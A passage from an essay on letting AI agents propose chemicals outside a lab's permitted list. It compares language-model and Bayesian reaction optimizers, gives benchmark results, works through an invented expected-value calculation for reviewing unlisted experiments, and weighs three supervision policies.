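The chemists also kept control of what went into the flask. Zhang and colleagues warn that Chemma might recommend incompatible conditions, especially in open reaction spaces, and want it used as a copilot under chemists' supervision. In Chemistry World's *LLMs could rewrite how AIs predict reactions and plan syntheses*, other chemists welcomed the approach but warned against depending on it "unthinkingly". The campaign therefore supports letting a model propose freely, but it doesn't show what would happen if the model could also start the experiments.

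### Openness or better ranking

A model can improve a discovery campaign by proposing reagents or reaction types that aren't on the permitted list, or by choosing better among those that are. Restricting the model to the list removes only the first benefit, so the loss depends on how much of the improvement comes from proposing new options.

Zhang and colleagues measured the second directly. Chemma predicted the yield of every combination in a closed set of Suzuki reactions, and the five most promising went first. A statistical model then learned how far the predictions were from the measured yields and corrected the rest:

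corrected yield = Chemma's prediction + estimated error

This method reached a best yield of 98.5% within 15 experiments, while an ordinary Bayesian optimizer needed at least 50 to do about as well. Both searched the same list, so the method needed fewer experiments only because it ranked the options better.

*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* found much the same with general-purpose models. It compared 18 of them with Bayesian optimization on six sets of reactions for which chemists had already measured every combination. The best language models matched or beat the optimizer on the five sets with a single goal. Their lead was greatest where good conditions were rare, as in a set of 4,608 couplings with 24 possible additives. Bayesian optimization did better on the sixth set, which had two competing goals and less familiar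 chemistry, and the study recommends it for unfamiliar chemistry. This weakens the case for openness, because unfamiliar chemistry is where an unexpected reagent would be worth most.

The colour-mixing agent adds a little more evidence, but only about a closed task. It matched its targets in fewer trials than the Bayesian optimizer, although on the second target the optimizer's best mixture had about half the agent's error. Qin and colleagues say that a firmer conclusion may need more experiments, and two of the five authors work for the company that makes the robot. Any advantage the agent had came from modelling the results well, because it had no new ingredients to propose and wasn't told that it was mixing colours.

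With real chemicals, a model may rely much more on what it has read. Möller and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and colleagues that replaced an agent's measured results with shuffled ones, and its performance hardly changed. Given open-ended choice, such an agent would probably suggest popular chemicals missing from the list. These can be very useful, as PAd₃ was, but they can also be dangerous, like sodium hydride in DMF, a mixture that can explode.

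A language model given more freedom won't necessarily use it, and people sometimes search more widely than models do. In a catalysis campaign described by Möller and colleagues, a language model concentrated on a narrow group of formulations. A team of experts, also limited to 160 experiments, tried more varied ones, and their catalyst was more active on average than those from two runs of the model.

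### How well current models choose conditions

*RxnOptBench* (2026) tests models on decisions that chemists recently faced. Papers about new reactions usually include a table of the conditions the chemists tried and the yield of each. The benchmark turns 552 of these tables, from 232 papers published in 2025, into 4,773 questions. Its scores combine yield with selectivity, or how strongly the reaction favours the wanted form of the product.

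| Task | Random choice | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one factor, such as the solvent, with the rest fixed | 36.5% | 48.6% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Choose the best complete set of conditions | 17.8% | 36.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Build the best complete set by choosing each factor | 5.9% | 16.1% (GPT-5.5) |

The best model picked the right complete set about twice as often as chance, but was still wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. Its choices scored 0.725 on average, on a scale where the best conditions score 1 and random choices score 0.540, so its wrong answers were often reasonable. Newer models may well do better. The models answered in one attempt, without running experiments and learning from them as an agent would, so the test mainly measures the quality of a first guess.

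In the last task, a model can combine individually sensible choices into an experiment that the chemists never reported. One table covers two temperatures (35 and 40 °C), two times (12 and 24 hours) and two solvents (DMF and DMSO). These make eight combinations, but the table has results for only four:

| Conditions | Yield |
|---|---|
| 35 °C, 24 hours, DMSO | 80% |
| 40 °C, 24 hours, DMSO | 57% |
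| 35 °C, 12 hours, DMSO | 36% |
| 35 °C, 24 hours, DMF | 26% |

Three models chose 40 °C, 24 hours and DMF, a combination missing from the tables. The yield might have been 10% or 90%, and nobody can know without running the experiment. The benchmark therefore gives such an answer no credit, though the answer isn't necessarily chemically wrong. Of the 552 sets that Gemini 3.1 Pro built, 278 were missing from the tables, 191 were measured but not the best, and 83 were the best.

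Openness is valuable because it allows untried experiments like these, which no benchmark made from past results can score. The tables also include only experiments that the chemists published, so the best row may not be the best experiment they ran.

### Putting a value on an unlisted experiment

A laboratory can treat each unlisted proposal as a bet. Its expected value, compared with staying on the list, is:

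V = p × B − (1 − c) × q × H − R

Here p is the chance that the experiment beats anything on the list, and B is what that result would be worth. q is the chance of an accident, and H is the harm it would do. A review uses resources worth R and catches a share c of the dangerous proposals. Without a review, both c and R are zero.

The following numbers are invented. An agent stuck at a poor yield proposes a solvent from outside its list. One such proposal in 20 gives a better result, worth $4,000. One in 500 causes an accident that costs $50,000 in damage and lost time. A review costs $40 and catches 90% of the dangerous proposals.

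Without review: 0.05 × 4,000 − 0.002 × 50,000 = 200 − 100 = $100

With review: 200 − 0.1 × 100 − 40 = $150

On these numbers the laboratory should allow the proposal and review it first. Changing one or two inputs gives the following results:

| Input changed | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$100 | +$150 |
| A better result is half as likely | $0 | +$50 |
| A review costs twice as much | +$100 | +$110 |
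| An accident costs $1 million | −$1,800 | −$40 |
| An accident costs $1 million, and review catches 99% | −$1,800 | +$140 |

The decision depends most on how severe an accident could be. If somebody could be badly hurt, a review that catches nine dangerous proposals in ten isn't good enough, and the laboratory should use only what is on the list. A review that caught more of them would reverse that conclusion. Halving the chance of success or doubling the price of a review affects the decision much less.

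The accident rate, q, is also the input a laboratory is least likely to know. Without a review, the expected loss from running an unlisted experiment exceeds the expected gain once q passes 200 / 50,000 = 0.004, or one accident in 250 proposals. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that, a laboratory would need to run about 750 unlisted experiments in a row without an accident, and the result would apply only to proposals like the ones it had already run.

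Someone who favours openness could fairly object that $4,000 leaves out the discoveries that matter most. If one proposal in 100,000 led to something worth $100 million, that would add an average of $1,000 to the value of each proposal. But nobody can estimate such a small chance from experience, and a laboratory could justify almost any experiment by imagining a large enough prize.

Waiting for a review usually only delays a discovery, whereas a serious injury can be permanent. The risk may also fall on a technician who gains nothing from a better yield. For both reasons, a laboratory could reasonably refuse any experiment that might seriously injure someone, even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. Most other proposals are better delayed than forbidden.

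### Three ways to keep some of the openness

A laboratory could let the agent propose anything but run only experiments that someone has assessed. The best argument for this is that it loses no ideas. The agent in the ethanol campaign could recommend a different formulation, and Chemma could name PAd₃, without putting a new chemical into a vessel. The software still has to check every request. In the study of 18 models, the interface was meant to force the models to choose from the valid options, but they sometimes named something else.

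The main drawback of restriction is that an agent learns nothing from experiments it can't run. Chemma's first two ligands did badly, and it suggested a good one after retraining on nine measured results. If proposals for unlisted reagents or reactions have to wait for review, the agent keeps making first guesses without results to learn from, and *RxnOptBench* suggests that first guesses are often wrong. The waiting proposals also add to the reviewers' work.

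Simulation could give the agent some feedback. *ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) describes simulated chemical processes in which an agent can experiment without using real materials, and the software rejects invalid actions. The paper does not claim that results will carry over to a physical laboratory. A simulator also models only the behaviour programmed into it, so it would reveal that Oxyma and DIC can produce hydrogen cyanide only if its programmers already knew about that reaction.

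Another policy allows a wide choice of chemicals at very small scale and a narrower choice as the amounts grow. A small quantity limits the energy an accident can release, and a yield measured on a few milligrams is often still informative. In the invented example, suppose that working in tiny vials cuts the cost of an accident to $2,000. An unreviewed proposal is then worth $196 and a reviewed one about $160, so reviewing each proposal is no longer worthwhile. The agent can also learn from its own unlisted ideas, which the first policy prevents.

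This policy works only if smaller amounts do less harm, which isn't always true of pressure or toxic gas. A laboratory would therefore still have to exclude some chemicals and mixtures at any scale. The policy is weakest after a reaction succeeds, because a chemist who gets a 90% yield in a tiny vial has a good reason to repeat the reaction in a flask. The larger run needs its own assessment, even if the small one has gone well many times.

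The third policy keeps the list fixed during a campaign and extends it between campaigns, or between rounds of a long one. Reviewers then have a definite set of additions to check, and one review covers every later experiment that uses them. Chemma's success would have fitted this policy well. After round 0 the team had three ligands and one solvent to consider, and the model had to stop for retraining anyway, so a check then might have taken an afternoon.

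If the list is bad, an agent that has to wait for additions may use the rest of its budget on solvents that there is already good reason to think won't work. The way people or software choose the additions can also keep the search close to what is already on the list. When La Agente Óptima expanded its search for laser molecules with fragments like those in its best candidates, the larger space still covered only about 0.6% of the possible combinations. Adding similar fragments is a sensible way to improve on a good result, but it is unlikely to lead to a very different one. A laboratory could reserve a few places on each new list for chemicals unlike any already there, provided that somebody checks them with everything else.

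None of these policies would have put nickel into Ziegler's vessel, because nobody knew to add it. A contaminant can also get into a closed search, where its effect looks like a failed run. Ziegler's group found out why their run had failed, but an optimizer set to make long chains would have recorded a poor result and moved on to the next experiment.
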